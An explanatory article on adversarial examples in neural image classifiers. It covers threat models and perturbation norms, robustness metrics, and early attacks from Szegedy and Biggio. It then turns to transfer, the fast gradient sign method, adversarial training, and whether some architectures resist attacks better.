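# Adversarial examples in neural networks and whether some architectures are more robust to them

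## Adversarial examples, perturbation size and the network types compared

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a neural network give a wrong answer. In the usual demonstration, a network labels a photograph correctly and then mislabels a copy that looks the same to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Researchers have studied them most in image classification, but *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) also mentions them in speech recognition, text and computer security.

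A neural network's architecture is the arrangement of layers and connections that a designer fixes before training. Training then sets the weights, the millions of numbers that determine what the network computes. The four architectures that matter most here are the fully connected network, the convolutional network, the vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer. It is difficult to determine whether some of them produce networks that are harder to fool, because two trained networks seldom differ only in architecture.

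### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier receives a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels as a list of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 × 3), one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. The network computes a score for every class, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and outputs the class with the highest probability.

A loss function measures how wrong that output is. The common choice is cross-entropy, $L(x,y) = -\log p_y$, where $x$ is the image, $y$ its true class and $p_y$ the probability the network assigns to that class. The loss rises from about 0.1 to 2.3 as $p_y$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

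During training the images stay as they are, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the loss down. An attacker does the reverse, keeping the weights and adjusting the image to push the loss up. The tool for this is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L(x,y)$, a list as long as the image itself. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that one pixel value increased. For a small change $\delta$ to the image,

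$$L(x+\delta,\,y) \approx L(x,y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x,y),$$

so anyone who has the gradient can tell which small changes hurt the network most.

### Threat models

A threat model defines the limits on an attacker. Limits are necessary because replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog would also change the network's answer. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). The capability is usually defined by a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, which means the attacker may add to the input any perturbation $\delta$ whose size, in a stated measure, is at most $\epsilon$.

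A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box tests, following the cryptographic principle that a defender should never rely on keeping the design secret. A network that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the reverse is not true. Secrecy is also weak protection because an adversarial example made for one network tends to fool others, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues observed transfer between networks with different numbers of layers and between networks trained on separate data.

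All this concerns worst-case failures, which an attacker searches for directly but random testing is bad at finding. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

### Measuring the size of a change

Most papers measure the size of a perturbation $\delta$ with one of two norms. The L-infinity norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Image files usually store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so L-infinity budgets are written as fractions of 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 on that scale.

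If an image has $d$ values, an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$ permits a change with an L2 length of at most $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, reached when the attacker moves every value by the full $\epsilon$. For a 32 × 32 colour image, $d = 3{,}072$ and $\sqrt{d} \approx 55.4$, so a budget of 8/255 permits an L2 length of about 1.74. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so even half that budget, 4/255, permits an L2 length of about 6.1.

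*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, set the perturbation budgets that many later papers use. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 images in ten classes, they are 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2. For ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a thousand classes, the L-infinity budget is 4/255. Each CIFAR-10 budget allows perturbations that the other forbids. A perturbation within the L-infinity budget can have three and a half times the L2 length that the L2 budget allows, while one within the L2 budget can change a single pixel value by half its range, sixteen times what the L-infinity budget allows. A ranking of networks under one norm may therefore not hold under the other.

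Some papers instead report an average per-pixel value, which is the L2 length divided by $\sqrt{d}$. Szegedy and colleagues give a distortion of 0.058 for a network that reads 28 × 28 greyscale images of digits, which corresponds to an L2 length of 0.058 × 28, or about 1.6.

Small-norm perturbations only crudely approximate what a real attacker might do, and Carlini and colleagues call this threat model "highly limited". They defend it by arguing that a network that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too.

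### Two measures of robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, at a given budget, is the share that it classifies correctly under every permitted change. Another approach drops the budget and asks, for each image, how small a change suffices:

$$\rho(x) = \min \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that the network misclassifies } x+\delta .$$

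Researchers then report the mean or median of $\rho$ over the test set. Robust accuracy at $\epsilon$ is the share of images with $\rho(x)$ greater than $\epsilon$, and it can rank two networks differently from the mean or median. Suppose the smallest change that fools network A is 0.1 on half its images and 2.0 on the other half, while for network B it is 0.8 on every image. A has the higher mean, 1.05 against 0.8, but at $\epsilon = 0.5$ its robust accuracy is 50% and B's is 100%.

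Nobody can compute a large network's robust accuracy or smallest adversarial perturbations exactly. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, because a better attack might have worked. Reported robust accuracies and smallest perturbations are therefore upper bounds on the true values. Certified methods prove lower bounds, but Croce and colleagues leave these methods out of the benchmark because the bounds are often far below the true values.

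### Four ways to process the same image

A fully connected network treats a 224 × 224 colour photograph as one list of 150,528 numbers. Every unit in the first layer has a separate weight for each number, so a layer of 1,000 units needs about 150 million weights. The design doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours, so the network could learn the task equally well if someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way. It also has to learn to recognise an object in the top left corner separately from the same object in the bottom right.

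A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters across the picture. Each output depends only on a small neighbourhood of pixels (locality), and each filter uses the same weights at every position (weight sharing). A filter covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, so 64 such filters have only 1,728. If the picture moves sideways, the map of filter responses moves with it, a property called shift equivariance. Pooling layers then summarise the responses over larger and larger areas, which makes the final label roughly shift-invariant, meaning that it stays the same wherever the object is.

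The vision transformer (ViT), introduced by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, adapts an architecture from language processing. It cuts the photograph into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector with a shared linear map. It then adds a position embedding to each vector, a learned list of numbers that marks the patch's location. The vectors pass through layers of self-attention that alternate with small fully connected blocks, which process each patch separately. In self-attention, the network computes a query, a key and a value from each patch vector. It compares each query with all the keys, turns the similarities into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. Each patch can therefore use information from any other patch from the first layer on, and the weights depend on the image.

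The ViT retains locality mainly by dividing the image into patches. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) reports experiments that removed even this by feeding a transformer single pixels, which gave better results than comparable models with patches. Locality therefore seems unnecessary for good accuracy on clean images, but its effect on robustness remains an open question.

The MLP-Mixer, introduced in *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021), starts from the same patches and arranges their vectors in a table, with 196 rows for the patches and one column for each feature (or channel). It applies one small fully connected network to every column, to mix information between places, and another to every row, to mix the features within a patch. The design uses neither convolution nor attention, and the mixing weights are the same for every image. Despite its name,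 the Mixer is quite different from a plain fully connected network. *MLP-Mixer* notes that it can be seen as a very special CNN, with filters as large as the whole image for the mixing between places. *Are we ready for a new paradigm shift?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) adds that the weights for this mixing belong to particular places, so a trained Mixer works at only one image resolution.

| | Fully connected | Convolutional | Vision transformer | MLP-Mixer |
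|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach of one layer | whole image | small neighbourhood | all patches | all patches |
| Same weights at every position | no | yes | yes, apart from position embeddings | within patches yes, between patches no |
| Spatial mixing depends on the image | no | no | yes | no |
| Built-in response to a shift | none | responses shift too; label roughly unchanged | partial | partial |

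### What a claim about architectures must specify

Robust accuracy at a given perturbation budget is a property of a trained network, not of its architecture alone, because the same architecture gives a different figure for every way of training it. The claim that architecture A is more robust than architecture B is therefore testable only if it specifies the training procedure, data, perturbation budget and attack. Under those conditions, networks of design A must have higher robust accuracy than networks of design B, and must do so again when someone repeats the training. Six other factors can produce or hide such a difference.

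The simplest is clean accuracy. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, write robust accuracy as clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate), where the success rate counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. Two networks can therefore have the same robust accuracy even though attacks succeed less often against one of them. A network with 90% clean accuracy and a 50% attack success rate has a robust accuracy of 45%, as does one with 75% clean accuracy and a 40% attack success rate.

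Matching networks by size is difficult. The base ViT has 86 million weights, while ResNet-50, a common CNN, has fewer than 30 million. Even networks with the same number of weights can need different amounts of computation. The 1,728 convolutional weights described above are used in about 87 million multiplications per image, because each one is applied at all 50,176 positions. In a fully connected layer, 1,728 weights are used in only 1,728 multiplications, one for each weight.

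The training recipe, meaning the optimiser, schedule, data augmentation and regularisation, can also affect a comparison. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares two CNNs and two transformers, all adversarially trained (trained on adversarial examples) at a budget of 4/255. One of the CNNs, a ResNet-101, had a shorter schedule and a different optimiser from the other three models, so any deficit it shows could come from its training rather than its architecture. Using the same recipe for every network doesn't fully solve this, because a recipe may suit one architecture better than another. In *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026), every adversarial training method tested lost performance on a ViT, which the paper attributes to a conflict between that architecture and current methods. *A Guide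 to Robust Generalization* (2025) criticises three earlier benchmarks for using one set of training hyperparameters throughout, and tunes them for each configuration instead. Studies should state whether they share one recipe or tune it for each network, because the two comparisons measure different things.

Models with different architectures are often pretrained on different data as well. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet without strong regularisation scored a few points below ResNets of similar size, but matched or beat them after pretraining on 14 to 300 million images. A difference between a published ViT and a published CNN may therefore come from their pretraining data rather than their architectures.

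Whether a network looks more or less robust at higher resolution can depend on the norm. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained networks on the same photographs at several resolutions and recorded the mean squared change needed to fool them on 90% of the images. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on photographs of food, the typical change per pixel value fell from about 4.5/255 at 64 × 64 pixels to 1.9/255 at 400 × 400, while the total L2 length rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. Croce and colleagues use a perturbation size of 4/255 for every ImageNet model whatever its resolution and treat resolution as a design choice, which is reasonable for a leaderboard but confounds a comparison of architectures.

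A weak attack overstates the robustness of networks it is poorly suited to. An attack can be weak because it uses too few steps or a poor step size, or because of gradient masking, where a network's gradients mislead the attacker even though adversarial examples exist. Croce and colleagues therefore test with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and exclude models whose design makes gradients useless to an attacker. A strong attack with too large a budget can hide differences between architectures by reducing the robust accuracy of all of them to zero. In their tests, a CIFAR-10 model trained only on unaltered images has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00% at an L2 budget of 0.5. Comparisons of networks without adversarial training therefore need to use smaller budgets or measure the smallest successful perturbation.

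## The 2013 discovery

### Attacks on spam filters and malware detectors

People were deliberately fooling trained classifiers years before anyone tried it on a deep network. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the research back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied attacks on spam filters, soon followed by Lowd and Meek. The filters were linear, meaning that they added up the weights of the words in a message. An attacker could misspell the words that most strongly indicated spam, or add words typical of legitimate mail, and the message stayed readable. Before 2010, researchers were already training filters with more even weights, so that a spammer would have to change more words.

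Nonlinear classifiers seemed to resist adversarial attacks. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files, a support vector machine (SVM). An SVM places the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples of each class, and theirs used a kernel function that lets the boundary curve. Their most aggressive attack worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files, which they attributed to the classifier's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli consider this explanation mistaken, because the attack was suited to linear classifiers and too simple to fool a nonlinear one.

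Šrndić and Laskov then helped to develop a better attack, which Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013. It works on any classifier whose score has a gradient. If the score $g(x)$ is positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones, the attacker starts from a malicious file $x_0$ and solves

$$\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{such that } d(x, x_0) \le d_{\max},$$

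by taking small steps down the gradient and returning to the permitted distance whenever a step goes too far. The aim is the most confident error within a budget, not the smallest change that works, because a defender could stop an input that only just crosses the boundary by adjusting the threshold slightly.

The main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, each represented by counts of about 100 keywords. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal can corrupt a file. Five to ten additions almost always got a file past a linear SVM. The curved SVM took more additions to evade, and neural networks with one hidden layer seemed "much more robust". Much of that robustness was illusory. The network's score is almost flat far from the boundary, so gradient descent stalled after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term to the attack that pulled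 each file towards typical legitimate files, it succeeded against the networks much more often. This is an early case of gradient masking, and of a weak attack making one type of model look safer than another.

The attacker didn't need a copy of the model either. Attacks worked almost as well when they were developed on a substitute classifier, trained on 100 files that the target model had labelled.

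Biggio and colleagues also altered a picture of a handwritten 3 until a classifier labelled it a 7. The picture came from MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale digits of 28 × 28 pixels. Biggio and Roli later described this as an attack on nonlinear learners, but the classifier was a linear SVM. The permitted change was also large, enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white. Szegedy and colleagues, by contrast, made adversarial images for deep networks with changes that people could hardly see.

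### The search for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues set out to understand what deep networks learn, not to study security. In the first half of their paper, they argued that single units carry no more meaning than random combinations of units. In the second half, they looked for the smallest change to an image that would change the label the network assigned to it. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected obvious changes to the objects or the background and was surprised that the changes were almost invisible.

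For an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label $l$ of the attacker's choice, the problem is

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that } f(x+\delta) = l \ \text{ and } \ x+\delta \in [0,1]^m,$$

where $f$ gives the network's label. The condition on the range ensures that the result is still a valid image. The condition on the label is harder to handle, because a label jumps from one class to another and has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty:

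$$\min_\delta \; c\,\|\delta\|_2 + L(x+\delta,\, l) \quad \text{such that } x+\delta \in [0,1]^m .$$

The loss $L$ is now measured against the wrong label, so bringing it down makes the network more confident in $l$. The constant $c$ is the price of distortion. If $c$ is too high, the cheapest solution is to leave the image almost as it was, and the attack fails. If it is too low, the attack works but changes more than necessary. The attacker therefore solves the problem for a series of values and looks for the highest price at which the label still changes. (Szegedy and colleagues write of finding the minimum $c$, which fits only if the constant multiplies the loss instead.)

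*Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015) multiplies the loss by the constant and gives an explicit algorithm for the search for it. The algorithm starts from a tiny constant and doubles it until the image fools the network, then repeatedly halves the interval between the highest value known to fail and the lowest known to succeed.

An optimiser called L-BFGS solves the problem for each value of the constant. It estimates the function's curvature from recent gradients, which lets it take better steps than plain gradient descent. Its box-constrained version keeps every pixel within range. The optimiser adjusts the pixels rather than the weights, so the problem has few variables by deep learning standards. Tabacof and Valle had 784 for a digit and 146,523 for a photograph.

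This procedure would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex. A deep network's loss isn't convex, so the optimiser can settle on a local minimum or find no adversarial example at all. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) reports that the method found an adversarial example for only one of 10,000 test digits against LeNet, a small convolutional network. But Szegedy and colleagues report success on every image they tried, and Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, fooled a different convolutional network on 100% of digits with a slightly simplified version of the attack. The failure on LeNet was therefore probably due more to how the attack was set up than to the network.

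### Results on digits and photographs

On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues attacked linear classifiers, fully connected networks with two hidden layers, and an autoencoder whose 400 hidden units fed into a linear classifier. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. The distortion in the table is the average per pixel for changes that reduce accuracy on the training images to zero. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights.

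| Model | Test error on unaltered digits | Average minimal distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 |
| Fully connected, two layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Fully connected, two layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder and linear classifier | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The networks with two hidden layers had less than a quarter of the best linear classifier's error, but fooling them took almost the same amount of distortion. Heavy weight decay more than doubled the distortion needed, but also nearly tripled the error. Even these six simple models would rank quite differently by clean accuracy than by distortion.

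For photographs, the researchers used AlexNet, a network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers that had won the ImageNet competition in 2012. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two steps on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel values. In the published examples, AlexNet labels every altered picture an ostrich, whatever its subject. The researchers also fooled a car detector they had built on a network of about a billion weights, which others had trained on unlabeled YouTube images.

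Whether the convolutional AlexNet looks more fragile than the fully connected digit networks depends on how the distortion is measured. AlexNet's average distortion per input value was 0.0065, about a ninth of the 0.058 for the digit network with 100 units per layer, so it looks more fragile by that measure. But AlexNet's input has about 150,000 values, so if the two averages use the same formula, its distortion has a total L2 length of about 2.5, against 1.6 for the digit network, which makes AlexNet look less fragile.

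Changing the unit would not settle the matter, because the networks do different tasks. The MNIST networks sort nearly black-and-white digits into ten classes, while AlexNet sorts photographs of objects into a thousand classes, some of which look very much alike. The networks also differ in size, training data and training method, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they had no results yet for convolutional networks on MNIST, but that first qualitative experiments with AlexNet gave them reason to believe convolutional networks "may behave similarly". They didn't claim to have ranked architectures. They used a convolutional digit network in the half of the paper about single units, which may be why Tabacof and Valle later wrote that Szegedy and colleagues had attacked one.

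A year later, Gu and Rigazio measured the distortion for networks trained on the same digits, including a convolutional one. The average was 0.084 and 0.087 for two fully connected networks, 0.098 for an autoencoder classifier and 0.095 for the convolutional network. Their printed formula leaves out the square root, so these figures may not be comparable with the earlier ones. Fooling the convolutional network took about a tenth more distortion than fooling the fully connected ones. This difference is too small to support a strong conclusion, since they tested only one convolutional network and the attack only approximates the minimum distortion. The results do suggest that convolution neither causes adversarial examples nor eliminates them.

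### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples were accidents of one training run by giving the adversarial digits made for each of the six models to the other five. If the examples were accidents, they should fool only the network they were made for.

Digits altered to fool the linear classifier with weight decay 0.01, at an average distortion of 0.1, also fooled the network with two layers of 100 units 35.9% of the time. Gaussian noise of the same size, which changes every pixel at random, caused no errors in that network, and noise three times as strong caused errors 5% of the time. The direction of the change fools the second network, and the size of the change explains very little of the effect.

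Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. The same linear classifier misclassified 13.7% of the digits altered to fool the network with 100 units per layer, compared with 10% of the unaltered training digits. The linear classifier with the heaviest weight decay misclassified 21.1% of the altered digits and 21.2% of the unaltered ones, so there was no sign of transfer to that model.

Part of the imbalance comes from the size of the changes. Each set of digits was distorted only as much as needed to fool its own model, so models that were harder to fool produced larger distortions, which cause more errors in other models. The most distorted digits (0.14) caused error rates of 34% to 76% in the other models, while the least distorted (0.058) caused 2% to 29%. Size doesn't explain everything, because the digits made for the autoencoder classifier were more distorted than those made for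 the network with 200 units per layer, yet they fooled the 100-unit network less often (9.4% against 20.3%). The autoencoder classifier was also the hardest model to fool with digits made for others.

All six models had been trained on the same images, so they might have shared quirks of that set. To check, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits into two halves. They trained two fully connected networks of different shapes on one half and a third network on the other, then made adversarial examples from the test digits. The smallest changes that fooled one of the first two networks caused an error rate of 5.9% in the third. The third network's error rate was 2.1% on the unaltered test digits and 2.4% on digits with noise of the same size.

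A minimal change moves an image just across one network's boundary, so a network whose boundary lies slightly further away will still classify it correctly. Szegedy and colleagues therefore enlarged the same changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, keeping their direction. The error rate of the network trained on the other half of the data rose from 5.9% to 43%, while noise of the same size caused an error rate of 2.7%. In the differently shaped network trained on the same half, the enlarged changes caused an error rate of 98%. Different training data weakens transfer, but much of it remains.

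Since the examples were not specific to one network, Szegedy and colleagues also tried training on them. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the training data of a network with two layers of 100 units, continually replacing some of the pool with new examples. The network's test error on unaltered digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. The error improved only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers. They didn't report whether the network had become harder to attack.

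### A bound on instability, layer by layer

The paper also asks how far a small change can grow on its way through a network. For each layer $\phi_k$, Szegedy and colleagues look for a number $L_k$ such that

$$\|\phi_k(x) - \phi_k(x+\delta)\|_2 \le L_k \, \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } \delta .$$

This is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix and sets negative results to zero, $L_k$ can be the largest singular value of the matrix. That value is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector, and setting negative numbers to zero never moves two outputs further apart. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each area, doesn't increase distances either. A convolution is also multiplication by a matrix, a very large and repetitive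 one, and the paper computes the singular values of that matrix efficiently with a Fourier transform.

The constants for successive layers multiply. For AlexNet's five convolutional layers they are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and for its three fully connected layers 3.12, 4 and 4. The product is about 790,000, even without counting the network's normalisation layers, so a tiny change to the image could in principle cause a very large change in the output.

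In practice, the change in the network's output need not reach the bound given by the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. To reach it, each layer would have to stretch its input most in exactly the direction that the previous layer's output moved, which is unlikely to hold through eight layers. Szegedy and colleagues stress that a large bound doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, whereas a small enough bound would rule them out. For the same reason, the larger constants of the convolutional layers are not evidence that convolution makes a network fragile. Szegedy and colleagues propose penalising the constants during training, and later Lipschitz-constrained designs build limits on them into the network itself.

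### Pockets in the space of images

To explain how a network could classify new images well but fail on nearly identical ones, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of very low probability that random sampling around an image would rarely find. They compared these to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line, although a number picked at random is almost never rational. A test set would then contain almost no adversarial examples, even though there is one close to nearly every test image.

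Their noise experiments fit the idea that such examples are hard to find by chance. In one figure, Gaussian noise makes the digits hardly readable to a person, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. The comparison with rational numbers can't be exact, though, because the networks' scores are continuous functions of the pixels. If a network scores the wrong class clearly highest for one image, it does the same for every image close enough to it. Each adversarial example is therefore surrounded by others, but how far they extend was an open question. Szegedy and colleagues said they didn't have a deep understanding of how often adversarial examples occur.

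Tabacof and Valle measured this space by adding random noise to adversarial images and checking whether the classifier still gave the wrong label. They used 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, with 100 random draws per image at each noise level. If the pockets were tiny, noise weaker than the original distortion should have been enough to escape them. Escaping completely took considerably stronger noise, especially for photographs, although the regions around the unaltered images were even more stable. Gu and Rigazio had already concluded that the blind spots are relatively large and continuous, after trying to clean adversarial digits with noise and recovering only some of them. By then Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had replaced the idea of pockets with a simpler explanation, that neural networks behave too much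 like linear classifiers.

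## The fast gradient sign method and the linear explanation

### One step along the sign of the gradient

If a network is close to linear around an image, an attacker can skip the long search that Szegedy and colleagues used and compute a damaging change from a single gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues derived this shortcut from the first-order approximation of the loss, in which a small change $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$, where $g = \nabla_x L(x,y)$. They asked which $\delta$ raises the loss most when no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. The sum has one term per pixel value, and the L-infinity budget limits each value separately, so the attacker can maximise the terms one by one. The largest possible value of $g_i\delta_i$ is $\epsilon|g_i|$. The attacker reaches it by raising the pixel by $\epsilon$ where the gradient is positive and lowering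 it by $\epsilon$ where the gradient is negative. The best perturbation is therefore

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big),$$

and the loss rises by about $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

Even a pixel with a tiny gradient moves by the full $\epsilon$, because the $L_\infty$ norm limits each pixel's change separately. An $L_2$ constraint limits the total length of the perturbation, so a larger change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others. The best step is then proportional to the gradient, $\delta = \epsilon\, g/\|g\|_2$.

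Goodfellow and colleagues chose the L-infinity norm because an 8-bit image file discards any detail smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range. They argued that a sensible classifier should ignore changes too small for the file to record. In one of their figures, an FGSM step of 0.007 changes how GoogLeNet, a convolutional network for ImageNet, labels a photograph. On that network's input scale, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit pixel value.

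### How small changes add up

Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum $w \cdot x$ of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, and every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.25 adds 0.25 to the pixels with positive weights and subtracts 0.25 from the others. Each change adds 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 to the sum, and all 784 together add 9.8. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the shift has a standard deviation of 0.0125 × √784 = 0.35.

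Suppose the sum is the log-odds of a two-class classifier that is 99% sure of the right answer, so it starts at about 4.6. The aligned change of 9.8 lowers it to −5.2, which makes the classifier more than 99% sure of the wrong answer. The random change typically leaves the classifier at least 98% sure of the right one.

For $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, the aligned shift is $\epsilon m n$, while the random shift grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. The aligned shift is 28 times as large as the random one for an image of a digit, and about 388 times as large for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues found noise almost harmless at sizes where their adversarial changes caused many errors.

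### What the attack did to different models

Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM on several MNIST digit classifiers at $\epsilon = 0.25$, with pixel values between 0 and 1. This is a large perturbation, with an L2 length of 0.25 × 28 = 7, more than four times the 1.6 that had been enough on average to fool a small fully connected network. They justify it by arguing that MNIST pixels are almost binary, ink or no ink, and that people can still read digits altered this much.

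Softmax regression is a linear classifier with one weighted sum per class. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs. The maxout network used for the digits is fully connected.

| Model | Error on FGSM digits | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Ensemble of twelve maxout networks | 91.1% | not given |
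| Multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine | 97.5% | not given |
| Radial basis function network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The maxout network makes fewer errors than softmax regression under FGSM, but that doesn't prove it is more robust. FGSM finds the worst possible change within the size limit for a two-class linear model. It only approximates that change for a deep network, so a better attack could fool the maxout network on digits where FGSM failed.

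A convolutional maxout network trained on CIFAR-10 misclassified 87.15% of FGSM images at $\epsilon = 0.1$, with an average probability of 96.6% on the wrong labels. This error rate is close to the fully connected network's 89.4% on MNIST, but the two aren't directly comparable. Preprocessing gave the CIFAR-10 values a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation rather than a tenth of the range from black to white. CIFAR-10 images also contain four times as many values as MNIST digits and are harder to classify. The paper reports no result for a convolutional network on MNIST or a fully connected one on CIFAR-10, so its results don't show which architecture is easier to fool.

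An ensemble of twelve networks failed about as often as a single network, although averaging many models might have cancelled out the quirks of each one. Even when the attack used the gradient of only one member, the ensemble's error was 87.9%, so most of the examples transferred to the other members. The Boltzmann machine in the table also learns what real digits look like, which had been suggested as a way to make a model safer. It misclassifies only 0.88% of unaltered digits, but it did worse under attack than the maxout network.

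The radial basis function (RBF) network is the one exception in the paper. Its output for a class depends on how far the image lies from a learned centre $\mu$:

$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \exp\!\big(-(x-\mu)^\top \beta\,(x-\mu)\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly the output falls with distance. A weighted sum keeps growing as the image moves further in the right direction, whereas an RBF unit responds only near its centre. The network still got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues nevertheless call RBF networks "naturally immune", in the sense that their confidence was only 1.2% on those errors, against 60.6% on unaltered digits. A system that rejects low-confidence answers could make use of this.

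The experiment is a limited test of that immunity because FGSM pushes an image away from the correct class but not towards the centre of a wrong one. An attack designed to produce confident errors might do better. The RBF network also generalises poorly because its units tolerate very little variation in the input. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper versions, but every model with enough of this quadratic behaviour to resist the attack had a high training error. They concluded that models that are easy to train are also vulnerable to adversarial examples.

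### Training on FGSM examples

Because FGSM is so cheap, Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new adversarial examples at every step of training. They minimised the average of two losses,

$$\tfrac12 L(x,\,y) + \tfrac12 L\big(x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)),\; y\big),$$

so that the network always trained against attacks on its current weights. For two-class logistic regression with labels $y = \pm 1$, the adversarial part has a closed form:

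$$\log\!\big(1 + \exp(-y(w\cdot x + b) + \epsilon\|w\|_1)\big), \qquad \|w\|_1 = \sum_i |w_i| .$$

The attack subtracts $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ from the classifier's margin. Adversarial training therefore favours small weights, much as a penalty on $\|w\|_1$ does, but its pressure fades once the margin is large enough, while the penalty's does not. On the first layer of a maxout network, even a penalty coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong and left the training error above 5%, while adversarial training worked well at $\epsilon = 0.25$.

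Adversarial training reduced the maxout network's error on FGSM digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. With 1,600 units per layer, the network's error on unaltered digits averaged 0.782% over five runs, compared with 1.14% for a network of the same size trained without adversarial examples. Training instead with random noise of $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at every pixel left the error on FGSM digits at 86.2%, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel out.

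The adversarially trained network remained overconfident on the adversarial examples it misclassified, with an average confidence of 81.4%. Its error rate was 17.9% on examples made for it and 19.6% on examples made for the original network. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one using examples made for another network, so FGSM wasn't finding the most damaging changes within the size limit. Researchers later found that networks trained on one-step attacks can fail badly against multi-step attacks.

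### The argument from linearity, premise by premise

The linear explanation starts from the claim that common networks behave almost linearly over the distance between an image and its adversarial copy. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers want near-linear behavior because gradients flow well through linear functions. Rectified linear units (ReLUs), which set negative values to zero, and maxout units are piecewise linear. Designers also tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly in the nearly straight part of the sigmoid's S-shaped curve. Convolutional and fully connected layers both compute weighted sums, so the argument applies equally to both.

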